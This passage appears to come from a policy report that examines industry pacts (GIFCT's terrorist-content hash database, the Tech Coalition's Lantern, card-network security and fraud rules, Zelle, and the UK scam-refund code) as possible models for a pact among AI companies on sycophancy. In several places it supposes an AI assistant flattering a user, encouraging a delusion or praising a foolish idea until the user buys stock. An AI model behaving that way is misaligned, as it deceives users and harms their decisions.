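Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched the infrastructure for the database in December 2016 and had established GIFCT by June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*. At first, members could add only images and videos produced by groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. In a call for research proposals, GIFCT (2021) said it had kept the scope narrow because sharing hashes is sensitive and members needed definitions they could agree on.

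That rule did not cover the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman who belonged to no group on the list live-streamed his assault on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT created a separate label for hashes of his footage and widened its criteria to include recordings that attackers make of their own violence. Its response also became the prototype for an incident protocol. By the end of 2025 the Christchurch label covered 90,772 hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. Many of them probably come from altered versions of one video. The label for a live-streamed attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 covers three hashes.

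GIFCT consulted experts for a year before proposing a further expansion, and it commissioned a human-rights assessment to guide the work (GIFCT, 2021). Members can now also add attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and web addresses that lead to such material.

The incident protocol has had three forms since September 2025. If an attacker or an accomplice has produced footage, GIFCT can declare a Perpetrator Content Incident, which lets members add hashes of the footage to the database. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but made no recording. An Incident Advisory is for events that are still unclear. Only a Perpetrator Content Incident requires a formal decision by GIFCT's operating board, which includes Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and elected members. GIFCT then alerts its members and the governments concerned, and later holds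 a debriefing with officials and civil-society groups.

In 2025 GIFCT and its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents. GIFCT activated the protocol for 14 of them, bringing the total since 2019 to 35. Only two of the 14 led to hash sharing, both live-streamed stabbings, in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. After an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October 2026, GIFCT announced an incident and closed it the next day (GIFCT, *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching*, 2026). The following month GIFCT (2026) reported a record number of activations over the past year. More activations could mean more attacks or a broader protocol, so the count is a poor measure of how many people saw the footage.

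### Who belongs and what the database holds

A company must meet six conditions to join GIFCT. It must publicly ban terrorist or violent extremist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, and show interest in new technical tools. It must also publish regular transparency reports, commit publicly to human rights, and support civil-society groups that oppose extremism. GIFCT's staff help applicants meet these conditions, and the board confirms new members.

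GIFCT's membership conditions change some companies' behaviour. Three platforms published their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with GIFCT's advisers, and six made a public commitment to human rights. But none of the conditions limits how much terrorist material a member may leave online or sets a deadline for removing it.

Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. That brought membership to 39, and it had reached 44 by November 2026. Anthropic makes the AI assistant Claude, and several earlier members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, also make assistants. GIFCT's *Membership* page did not list OpenAI as a member in September 2026.

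A company can join GIFCT without using its database. GIFCT lists 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, and none of the seven newcomers is among them. The listed services mostly host material that users upload, so Anthropic's absence is unsurprising. An AI company can still receive GIFCT's incident alerts and expert briefings, and in 2025 GIFCT ran a working group on how extremists exploit AI.

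At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 text documents), or nearly six hashes per item. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year, increasing the total by about 5%, but the number of distinct items hardly changed from the 408,000 that GIFCT (2025) had counted at the end of 2024. The new hashes may be mostly further versions of known files, or members may have removed old items as fast as they added new ones.

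GIFCT spent only $215,588 on the database and incident response in 2025, less than 7% of its $3.2 million total. Members pay separately for the engineers who connect their systems and the moderators who check matches, which helps explain why a company might join and never connect.

### Child-abuse hash lists

Lists of child-abuse hashes use the same mathematics but have a much firmer legal basis. A terrorist video can lawfully appear in a news report or a historian's archive, but an image of child abuse has almost no lawful use outside criminal investigations and the organisations that compile the lists. Analysts therefore rarely need to ask why somebody posted it. In the United States, a company that finds apparent child-abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. The law does not require companies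 to search for it, which matters under American limits on government searches.

Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* explains why the organisation's own list of terrorist material is harder to build than lists for other online harms. Terrorist groups release files irregularly and through channels they control, and efforts against other harms benefit from decades of legal development and investment.

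The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, requires every company that licenses its hash list to state which products use the list, at what point they scan for matches and in which countries, according to IWF's *Hash List Global Deployment Audit*. GIFCT leaves such decisions to each member. A similar form at GIFCT would take members little effort and could show whether a company checks every upload or has merely obtained access to the hashes.

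### Lantern and signals about accounts

Hash lists can stop a known image from spreading but cannot identify an adult who is befriending a child on a gaming service and plans to move the conversation elsewhere. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 companies that works against online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern in 2023 to deal with such cases. Members use it to share account details, web addresses, keywords and hashes.

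One case began when police asked Meta to help investigate a man who was producing and distributing abuse material. Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money or goods. It reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, closed the accounts and reported them. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments on its own, because they looked much like any others. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to multiple arrests.

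Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025, including 28 technology companies and three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, nearly as many as in the previous two years combined. Web addresses made up 574,702 of these, hashes 369,230, and keywords and AI prompts 32,729. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information, the kind of signal that most clearly sets Lantern apart from a hash list.

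The number of signals rose, but two of the three main enforcement counts fell sharply. The 2024 enforcement figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

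The Tech Coalition calls the 2025 figures a minimum, because companies report results voluntarily and only 26 did so. It also warns that changes in how companies record results affect comparisons between years. The coalition's plans point to other reasons the figures may be low. It wants members to send more account information, which had declined, and more recent signals, since recipients have often dealt with older activity already. A low count could be good news where recipients had already acted, because companies would be catching offenders without help.

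Lantern imposes more duties than GIFCT on the companies that share data. Each signal must relate to a breach of the sender's child-safety rules, be necessary and proportionate, and carry a standard tag. Members complete annual training and a compliance review. When the apparent offender is a child, they limit sharing to the company directly concerned. No signal triggers an automatic penalty, and recipients must find a breach of their own rules before they act.

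Participation is still uneven. In 2025, 23 of the 31 companies met the programme's standard for regular engagement, up from 12 a year earlier. Five had connected their own software to Lantern, four had no access yet, and 22 looked up signals by hand through a web page, which makes it hard to check hundreds of thousands of them.

### Disputes over what goes in and what comes down

Most criticism of these pacts concerns GIFCT, because people disagree about terrorism far more than about child abuse. Only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can see the database. A user whose video is removed after a match cannot look up the entry or ask GIFCT's members to correct it in public. GIFCT responds that it publishes its inclusion criteria and annual statistics, and that the hashes contain no user data. These measures protect privacy and show what members are supposed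 to add, but outsiders still cannot check what members have added.

The categories leave room for judgment. About 92% of hashes are labelled by the type of behaviour in the material, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Graphic violence accounts for 16%, recruitment and instruction for 6%, and credible threats of imminent attack for 2%. Threats are fairly easy to recognise, but whether a song or a portrait of a dead fighter glorifies terrorism can depend on the language, the place and the person posting it.

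GIFCT relies on members to catch one another's mistakes. A member can mark whether it agrees that a hash belongs in the database and is labelled correctly, and other members can see the response. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes, and most of it was favourable. This is some evidence that those hashes were sound, but members do not choose which hashes to review at random, so the result cannot be extended to the other 98%.

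Over-removal is the more serious criticism. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported a UN special rapporteur's concern that sanctions lists often reflect political decisions and lack due process. Because several UN lists target al-Qaida, the Taliban and Islamic State, the journal expected wrongful removals to disproportionately affect Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quoted a Twitter employee who said aggressive enforcement against Islamic State could also flag Arabic-language broadcasters.

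GIFCT acknowledges that counter-terrorism focuses disproportionately on Islamist extremism and presents its wider criteria as part of the remedy. These criteria allow members to add footage of a white supremacist who belongs to no listed group. However, they also bring in more borderline material, so GIFCT may have reduced the amount of terrorist material it misses while increasing the amount of other material it wrongly includes.

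GIFCT also points out that adding a hash does not automatically remove content, because each member reviews matches under its own rules. This is a good safeguard at a company with many moderators, but the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* notes that smaller platforms have less capacity to review material. It also notes that companies may be unable to restore deleted files even when they are evidence, such as a video of an execution that might be the best record of a war crime.

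Lantern carries a similar risk for accounts. The consultancy BSR, which assessed the programme for the Tech Coalition before its launch, warned that signals lose context as they pass between companies. If several companies acted on the same mistaken signal, an innocent person could lose their email, payment and social media accounts within days. BSR also thought that legal pressure might lead companies to act on every signal automatically. A regulator that pressed a voluntary programme to do more could therefore weaken the review that protects innocent users.

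### Members that do little and companies that stay out

Other critics think the pacts require too little. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* pointed out that GIFCT had no enforcement mechanism and no standard for speedy removal. A company could cite its membership as proof that it had met its responsibilities. GIFCT replies to such complaints that its members run different services under different rules. That is true, but members could share a deadline for checking matches and still have different rules about what to remove.

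New Public also named Streamable, a video host that seemed to have played a significant role in keeping the Buffalo video in circulation. Neither Streamable nor TikTok belonged to GIFCT at the time of the attack. Streamable joined in 2024 and TikTok in 2025, and pressure after a visible failure may have helped bring them in. However, neither is among the 23 services that GIFCT names as using or connecting to the database.

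GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee reported in its *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) that many new members were subsidiaries of other companies and that the newcomers were not platforms with high evidence of terrorist content. It added that many riskier platforms may not want to join. The committee included government officials and civil-society experts, but GIFCT's board could reject the committee's advice if it gave reasons.

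GIFCT has since recruited more companies, including Bluesky and Spotify in 2026, and offers applicants free help with their policies. It has no way to compel a platform that welcomes extremists, and members can easily leave. X, which helped found GIFCT as Twitter, ended its membership in 2025 and kept operating as before. GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal safety work.

Even cooperative companies miss a lot of material. A report that GIFCT produced with the UK Home Office found that extremist files remained available on file-sharing services despite hash matching, bans and reporting tools. The services found it particularly hard to monitor links that people posted elsewhere.

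### What outsiders have checked

GIFCT commissioned or hosted most of the outside scrutiny of its database. In 2024, researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, led a working group of members and experts from six government and civil-society organisations. According to GIFCT (2025), the group reviewed the inclusion criteria, identified barriers that kept members from giving feedback on hashes, and recommended changes to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT promised to make these changes during 2025.

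GIFCT has acted on part of this. It built a portal that gives members research and guidance, drawing on the group's findings and those of a later group of investigators from member companies. Skip Gilmour's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (2026) reports that the investigators wanted GIFCT to help members share signals other than hashes, with safeguards and advice from human-rights experts. GIFCT then drew up a new agreement for sharing these signals. The feedback problem has hardly improved, since members had commented on about 2% of hashes both at the end of 2024 and a year later.

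BSR has done paid assessments of the human-rights risks of both GIFCT and Lantern. For Lantern, it recommended investigating third-party audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme had matured. The Tech Coalition later hired BSR for two more reviews, one of AI-generated abuse material and one of the financial members. GIFCT and the Tech Coalition deserve credit for publishing recommendations they had not yet met. Such reviews can improve a pact's rules, but they do not measure how many wrongful removals occur or how much less abuse people see.

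An auditor could directly measure how much listed material each member catches and how many database entries are wrong. For the first test, with the companies' consent, the auditor could add hashes of harmless test pictures to a database, upload altered copies to each member's service and count how many the member caught within an hour. For the second, a qualified outsider could check a random sample of real entries against the inclusion criteria to estimate the error rate. Only authorised analysts could do this for child-abuse material. Both tests would cost little compared with what members spend on moderation, but each would let outsiders compare members by name, which may be why companies prefer to report totals.

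### Material with no earlier copy

Hash matching works only after someone has found a file and added its hash to a list. An image generator can make a new abusive picture for each request, and that picture will not match any listed hash when it is first uploaded. Once analysts have found it, companies can use its hash to block further copies, but the offender can generate another picture faster than analysts can review the last one. Companies then need classifiers, programs that estimate from a new picture's features whether it is abusive, but classifiers also make mistakes.

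Hash matching works even less well for text. Only about 200 of the 408,000 distinct items in GIFCT's database are text documents, mostly long files that people pass around unchanged. An AI assistant composes each reply for one user in a private conversation. If a company stored a hash of a reply that encouraged a user's delusion, it would not match a later reply that gave the same encouragement in different words.

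Lantern's members partly get around this problem by sharing information about the tools. They exchanged 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All the 2025 signals were web addresses, most commonly links to "undressing" services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Social media companies supplied all of them, and the Tech Coalition planned to seek more signals in 2026 from companies that offer AI products.

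An assistant's maker could usefully join that exchange, for example by reporting accounts that repeatedly request abusive images. Sycophancy gives companies no such accounts to report, since a user who receives a flattering reply has broken no rule. Companies in a pact on sycophancy would have to share something other than fingerprints of bad replies, such as methods for testing their models.

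## Payment networks that enforce security rules by contract

GIFCT cannot fine a member that leaves a massacre video online, but card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can charge fees through their contracts with banks, which pass the networks' rules on to the shops they serve. Visa, for example, can charge a shop's bank $8 for every disputed payment once the shop's fraud rate passes a set level.

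### How a card payment works

Most card payments involve a shopper, a merchant, two banks and a network, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The issuer is the bank that gave the shopper the card. The acquirer is the bank that handles card payments for the merchant. Suppose a shopper pays for a $100 coat with a Visa card:

1. The merchant's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer.
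2. The acquirer forwards the request through Visa's network to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks the account and approves the payment.
4. The issuer pays the acquirer through Visa and bills the shopper.
5. The acquirer pays the merchant, less a fee.

If the fee is $2.20, the issuer might keep $1.70 of it, the acquirer 30 cents and Visa 20 cents. If the shopper later disputes the payment, the issuer can reverse it through a chargeback without anyone having to go to court. The chargeback takes the money back from the acquirer, which usually recovers it from the merchant.

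The merchant's contract is with the acquirer. Visa's rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system, so Visa tells merchants to look in their acquirer contracts for further requirements. An acquirer that may have to pay Visa's fines therefore writes its merchant contracts so that it can recover those fines from the merchant.

A merchant that dislikes the rules can change acquirers, but the new acquirer has to follow the same rules. It will also probably check MATCH, a Mastercard database of merchants that other acquirers have dropped, where entries normally stay for five years. The merchant could instead stop taking Visa cards. Suppose it sells $1 million of goods a year, 40% of them on Visa cards, and half of those customers would shop elsewhere if it did. It would lose $200,000 in sales and, at a 30% gross margin, $60,000 in gross profit. Ignoring the card fees it would save,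 the merchant would rather pay fines of up to $60,000 a year than stop taking Visa.

Because banks around the world join the same networks, these contracts can serve some of the purposes of an international law. For example, Mastercard is introducing a mandatory identifier for each transaction worldwide. It began monitoring compliance in June 2026, started sending notices in July, set a deadline of 1 December and will start charging for failures on 31 January 2027, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*. The Vienna accord on scams has no such timetable for any of its commitments.

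### The card industry's data-security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard's 12 main requirements include encrypting card data sent over public networks, limiting which employees can see the data and testing security regularly. One rule forbids merchants from keeping a card's three- or four-digit security code after the issuer approves a payment, so a thief who later breaks into their systems cannot steal it.

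The checks depend on a merchant's size. A merchant that takes more than 6 million Visa payments a year needs an annual assessment by a qualified assessor, whom it normally hires itself. Most small merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and some also need a quarterly scan by an approved company.

The council writes the standard but leaves punishment to the networks. After criminals hacked Genesco, an American shoe retailer, in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers more than $13 million, mostly to compensate issuers. The acquirers collected the money from Genesco, which denied breaking the rules and sued Visa in 2013 to get it back. Genesco had to pay before a court heard its case, and few voluntary pacts could force a company to do that.

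A company can pass an assessment and still be vulnerable. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its tills. A Visa executive said in 2009 that investigators had never found a company to be compliant at the time it was breached. That claim is hard to test, because investigators who know a breach occurred can usually find a requirement the company missed. An annual audit of an AI assistant would also go out of date quickly, because an update can change the assistant's behaviour within days, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT did.

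### Fines for too much fraud

PCI DSS prescribes precautions, while fraud-monitoring programmes measure results. In 2025 Visa merged three older programmes into one, which covers online and other remote payments. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for each merchant and acquirer:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

In most regions, a merchant now exceeds the limit if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month and its ratio is at least 1.5%, down from 2.2% before April 2026. In *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, the payment processor Checkout.com puts the fine at $8 per report or dispute. Visa starts charging only after more than one breach in 12 months, according to its *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*.

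A merchant with 100,000 payments and 1,600 reports and disputes a month has a ratio of 1.6%, and its fines for the month come to 1,600 × $8, or $12,800. If better checks cut reports and disputes to 1,400, the fines stop. A smaller merchant with 10,000 payments and 500 reports has a higher ratio, 5%, but too few reports to exceed the merchant limit.

Smaller merchants can still face pressure from their acquiring banks. Visa's limits for an acquirer's whole portfolio begin at 0.5%, a third of the merchant limit, so an acquirer has reason to restrain or drop fraud-prone merchants that Visa would not fine individually. Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the cost to the merchants responsible, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

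Merchants can improve the ratio without preventing any fraud. Visa generally doesn't count disputes that merchants resolve before they become formal, so a quick refund helps the shopper and the merchant's record even though the thief keeps the goods. But merchants don't fully control the ratio, because the fraud reports come from issuers.

### The liability shift for chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the data can make a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy almost useless. Chips protect shoppers only if banks issue chip cards and merchants install terminals that can read them. For years, American merchants had little reason to pay for new terminals because the issuing banks bore most counterfeit losses.

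From 1 October 2015, the networks made the merchant bear the loss if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips. The issuer still paid if both it and the merchant had adopted chips, or if neither had. The networks postponed the October 2020 deadline for petrol pumps to April 2021 because of the pandemic.

Suppose criminals use counterfeit cards to take $900 of goods from an electronics shop each year. New terminals would cost the shop $400 a year and stop all of these thefts.

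| | Shop's annual cost with old terminals | Shop's annual cost with new terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | $0 | $400 |
| After the shift | $900 | $400 |

Before the shift, the shop saves $400 by keeping its old terminals, although its choice costs the issuers $900. After the shift, it saves $500 by upgrading. A nearby florist that loses only $100 a year to fraud would still keep its old terminals, because it isn't worth spending $400 to prevent $100 of fraud. But once the electronics shop and other neighbours upgrade, criminals will look for old terminals, which may raise the florist's losses. If those losses exceed $400, the florist will upgrade too.

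The florist had to pay for fraud when it occurred, so the networks did not need to inspect the shop or prove that it had been careless. A counterfeit payment has a date, an amount and a known terminal. Sycophancy has no comparable trigger for liability, because a user whom an assistant has flattered into a bad decision may never trace the loss to the assistant.

### Fraud after 2015

The shift spread the use of chip technology. A chip terminal read a chip card in less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments in 2015 and in nearly 90% in 2022, according to Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed. The shift's effect on fraud is less clear.

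Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell 66% between June 2015 and June 2017 at merchants that had completed the upgrade, according to PaymentsJournal. That figure leaves out merchants with old terminals, where criminals could still use counterfeit cards, while Hayashi's figures include them. She used Federal Reserve data from large debit-card issuers. She separated networks where American shoppers traditionally signed for purchases, such as Visa and Mastercard, from networks where they traditionally entered a PIN, such as STAR and Pulse. The 2023 figures come from her February 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed.

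| Counterfeit debit fraud per $100 of in-person spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | 9.0¢ | 6.6¢ | 9.1¢ | 8.0¢ |
| STAR, Pulse and similar networks | 3.2¢ | 4.4¢ | 1.7¢ | 2.2¢ |

On Visa and similar networks, the rate fell by 27% in the first two years, far less than the 66% Visa reported at upgraded shops, and by 2021 the improvement had disappeared. Hayashi suggests that criminals were stealing card data with hidden devices, then making counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal cannot read a chip, it may use the magnetic stripe instead. These figures do not prove that the shift failed, because they exclude credit cards and counterfeiting might have grown much faster without chips. But they show that the fall at upgraded shops was a poor guide to the whole system.

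Counterfeit fraud was lower in other countries, at about 0.1 cents per $100 in Australia and France in 2021. Many countries also required a PIN with the chip, which makes a stolen card harder to use. American credit-card networks and debit networks such as Visa's instead started with signatures, then dropped them in 2018. On those debit networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023.

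Experience abroad also suggested that criminals would move online, where shoppers type in a card number and the chip isn't used. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) used British, French and Australian data to anticipate American trends. Remote payments rose from 44% of debit-fraud cases in 2018 to 70% in 2019, according to an industry survey reported in American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. That increase is consistent with a move online, but the share could also have risen because other kinds of fraud fell. If 44 of 100 cases were remote and the other 56 fell to 19, the remote share would reach 70% with no additional remote cases.

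However, remote fraud rates on STAR, Pulse and similar networks rose more before the shift than after it. They went from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, then rose by less than 3 cents in the next two years, according to the Kansas City Fed. Hayashi found no significant increase on either type of network immediately after the shift, perhaps because criminals could still make money from counterfeit cards in shops.

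Remote fraud did grow later, by more than 10 cents per $100 on STAR, Pulse and similar networks between 2021 and 2023, although they carried only 5% of remote debit spending. By 2023 the rates on both types of network were above Australia's 19.2 cents and the European Economic Area's 10.3 cents. European law requires strong checks of a shopper's identity for many online payments, which may explain part of the difference. As spending moves online, online losses grow even if the fraud rate stays the same. The liability shift gave merchants a reason to secure in-store payments, but the networks needed other rules to protect online payments.

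### Zelle and the banks that own it

Zelle is a US network for sending money from one bank account to another. Seven large banks, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, own its operator, Early Warning Services. A Zelle transfer usually arrives within minutes, and the sender has no equivalent of a card chargeback.

US law generally requires banks to refund transfers made without the customer's permission, but usually not those a scammer tricks the customer into making. Since June 2023, Zelle's own rules have required banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams, such as when a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. The rules don't cover someone who pays for concert tickets that never arrive. Britain has made refunds compulsory for many kinds of bank-transfer scam.

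In December 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning Services and three of its owners for failing to protect customers. It dropped the case in March 2025 on terms that bar it from suing again on the same claims. By then President Trump had fired the bureau's head and his administration had halted nearly all its work, according to Fortune (2025). The outcome is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

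New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed a similar case under state law in August 2025. She alleges that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion from consumers because Zelle refused to adopt critical safety features. Prosecutors say Zelle introduced basic safeguards only in 2023, four years after proposing them and under pressure from federal investigators (中财网, *纽约法官拒Zelle驳回欺诈诉讼 七大银行被追责*, 2026). The American Bankers Association asked the court to dismiss the case (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*, 2026).

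On 20 July 2026 the judge let nearly all of the case proceed. She held that James had adequately alleged misconduct by Early Warning Services itself in how it designed, monitored and marketed the network, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the company broke the law. The company plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026).

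Early Warning Services says that fraud and scams make up only 0.02% of Zelle transactions, or one in 5,000 (Payment Expert, 2026). This is a share of transactions, not of dollars, so a stolen $3,000 counts the same as a $20 share of a restaurant bill. The figure also doesn't show who bore the loss. A network with a low fraud rate can still hurt consumers more than one with a higher rate if its victims seldom get their money back.

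Zelle objects that scams start before any money moves and that James's approach would give criminals "guaranteed payouts". False claims are a real risk, because two friends could stage a scam and ask the bank for a refund. Card issuers face false claims too, but they investigate disputes instead of refusing them all.

Zelle's operator also has contracts with its member banks and could have used them to impose a broad liability shift. But a generous refund policy would have cost Zelle's owners money, whereas Visa and Mastercard's 2015 shift moved losses onto merchants, who did not write the rules. The makers of AI assistants would be in the same position as Zelle's owners if they wrote a pact on sycophancy. The New York ruling gives them another reason for caution, because a court may hold the body that runs a pact responsible for weak rules.

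### Purchases by AI agents

An AI agent that shops for its user does not fit the older card rules, which assume that either the shopper or the merchant starts each payment. Visa released rules for agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents that month, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (FBT Gibbons). Mastercard was instead setting conditions through products such as Agent Pay.

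Visa divides authentication among several companies. The agent's provider must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user sets and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for approved uses. In Visa's European programme, the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity with a passkey, such as a fingerprint check on a phone. Merchants can use a Visa protocol to check a digital signature showing that the agent is approved. By July 2026, more than 30 European issuers and four merchants were handling real purchases this way, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

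These checks help catch impostors. If a criminal still gets through, existing rules generally make the issuer bear the loss, according to Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay (Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). A mistake by a genuine agent is harder to deal with. Goodwin's lawyers imagine an agent that books a flight within the user's budget but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The purchase passes every authentication check even though the ticket is useless.

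| Network | Who pays for a genuine agent's mistake |
|---|---|
| Visa | The cardholder, whom the rules treat "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" |
| Mastercard | No specific public rule, so older dispute rules apply |
| American Express | American Express, under a planned guarantee, if the agent is on its register and sent proof of what the customer wanted |

American Express announced its guarantee in April 2026, but its web page *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something for "the future" and says the specifications for registering agents are still in development. Under US law, a user's protection also depends on the type of card. With a debit card, giving an agent the card details normally counts as permission, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. With a credit card, the user may be able to dispute goods that they did not accept or that did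 not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears that loss.

Visa's answer differs from the chip-card shift, which held liable the party that could install the precaution. A cardholder can set a $500 limit but can't teach the agent to notice an impossible flight connection, as the agent's maker can. Users may still sue the maker when an agent exceeds their instructions, but few would hire a lawyer over one plane ticket. Suresh reports that no liability shift for agents exists yet, although EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card specifications, has set up a task force on agent payments.

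Even a good liability rule would not cover the harm caused by sycophancy. If an assistant praises a foolish business idea until the user tells it to buy $5,000 of stock for it, the records will show an approved agent carrying out a genuine instruction. Payment rules can establish that the user agreed to the purchase, but the assistant's flattery had already swayed that decision.

Agents can also pay without a card network. Coinbase's x402 system lets them settle purchases in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 gives consumers no right to a chargeback, so the networks' rules would protect only users whose agents kept paying by card.

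### The objection to the networks' power

Merchants have so few alternatives to the payment networks that the networks can impose and enforce security rules on them, but can also overcharge them. Critics distrust the networks for this reason. The US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it had illegally monopolised debit-card networks, and said that Visa handled more than 60% of the country's debit payments. In June 2026 a federal judge gave initial approval to a proposed $200 billion settlement between Visa, Mastercard and millions of merchants, despite dozens of objections, according to Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval*. Both disputes mainly concern fees and competition.

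The shift to chip cards gives critics some of their best evidence. On Visa and similar debit networks, merchants' losses from in-person fraud reached 7.9 cents per $100 in 2021, while issuers' losses had fallen to 4.3 cents. Merchants had paid for new terminals and were bearing more of the fraud losses, and the fraud rate was higher than in 2017. The networks had also chosen not to require a PIN, which would have added protection. Walmart sued Visa in 2016 for the right to require one on debit purchases, arguing that it was safer. A PIN would also have let Walmart send payments over rival networks that often charged less, so both companies had money at stake in the security rule.

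Some lawful businesses pay more because of what they sell. In 2026, Mastercard introduced charges in several regions of 2 cents per payment plus 0.1% of its value for merchants it classes as high-risk, on top of a $1,000 annual registration fee. A high-risk merchant with $2 million of sales across 40,000 payments would owe $3,800 a year, even if none of its customers had ever reported fraud. The charges could be fair if these merchants cost the network more to supervise, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Visa also leaves some security details and competitive information out of its public rulebook.

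Being excluded from a payment network does more damage to a business than a fee. Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in 2010, although no court had convicted it of a crime. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, removed some adult games after pressure from payment companies. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could harm its brand. Security rules reach small shops through a chain of contracts, and that chain can also make it hard to find out who decided to ban a product.

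Limiting the networks to precise rules against fraud would reduce this danger without removing their power to fine. A merchant can measure and contest a published threshold of 1.5%, whereas a rule about harm to a brand can cover almost anything unpopular. Merchants would also need a way to appeal to someone outside the network before losing access to card payments. Apple and Google have similar but weaker power over companion apps through their app stores, and a ban on "harmful" chatbots would also let them exclude lawful products.

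## Voluntary scam codes that became law in the United Kingdom and Australia

British banks agreed in 2019 to refund many victims of bank-transfer scams under a voluntary code, and in October 2024 a regulator replaced the code with a compulsory rule. Both covered the same kind of fraud at many of the same banks, so comparing them helps show what legal force adds to a voluntary code. Australia has passed a broader law that also covers telephone companies and online platforms, but most of its duties don't start until March 2027.

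### The British refund code of 2019

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks somebody into sending money, for example to buy a camper van that doesn't exist or invest in a fake company. British law already made banks refund most payments that a customer had not authorised, but APP victims had to rely on their bank's goodwill.

In 2018 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, brought industry and consumer representatives together to write a voluntary code, according to the regulator's page *The Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM) Code*. The code took effect on 28 May 2019, according to BCLP's *Authorised Push Payment Scams The Voluntary Code* (2019). Banks that signed it promised to detect scams, keep money launderers from using their accounts and refund customers who were "not to blame", according to *The CRM Code* by the Lending Standards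 Board, the industry body that monitored compliance.

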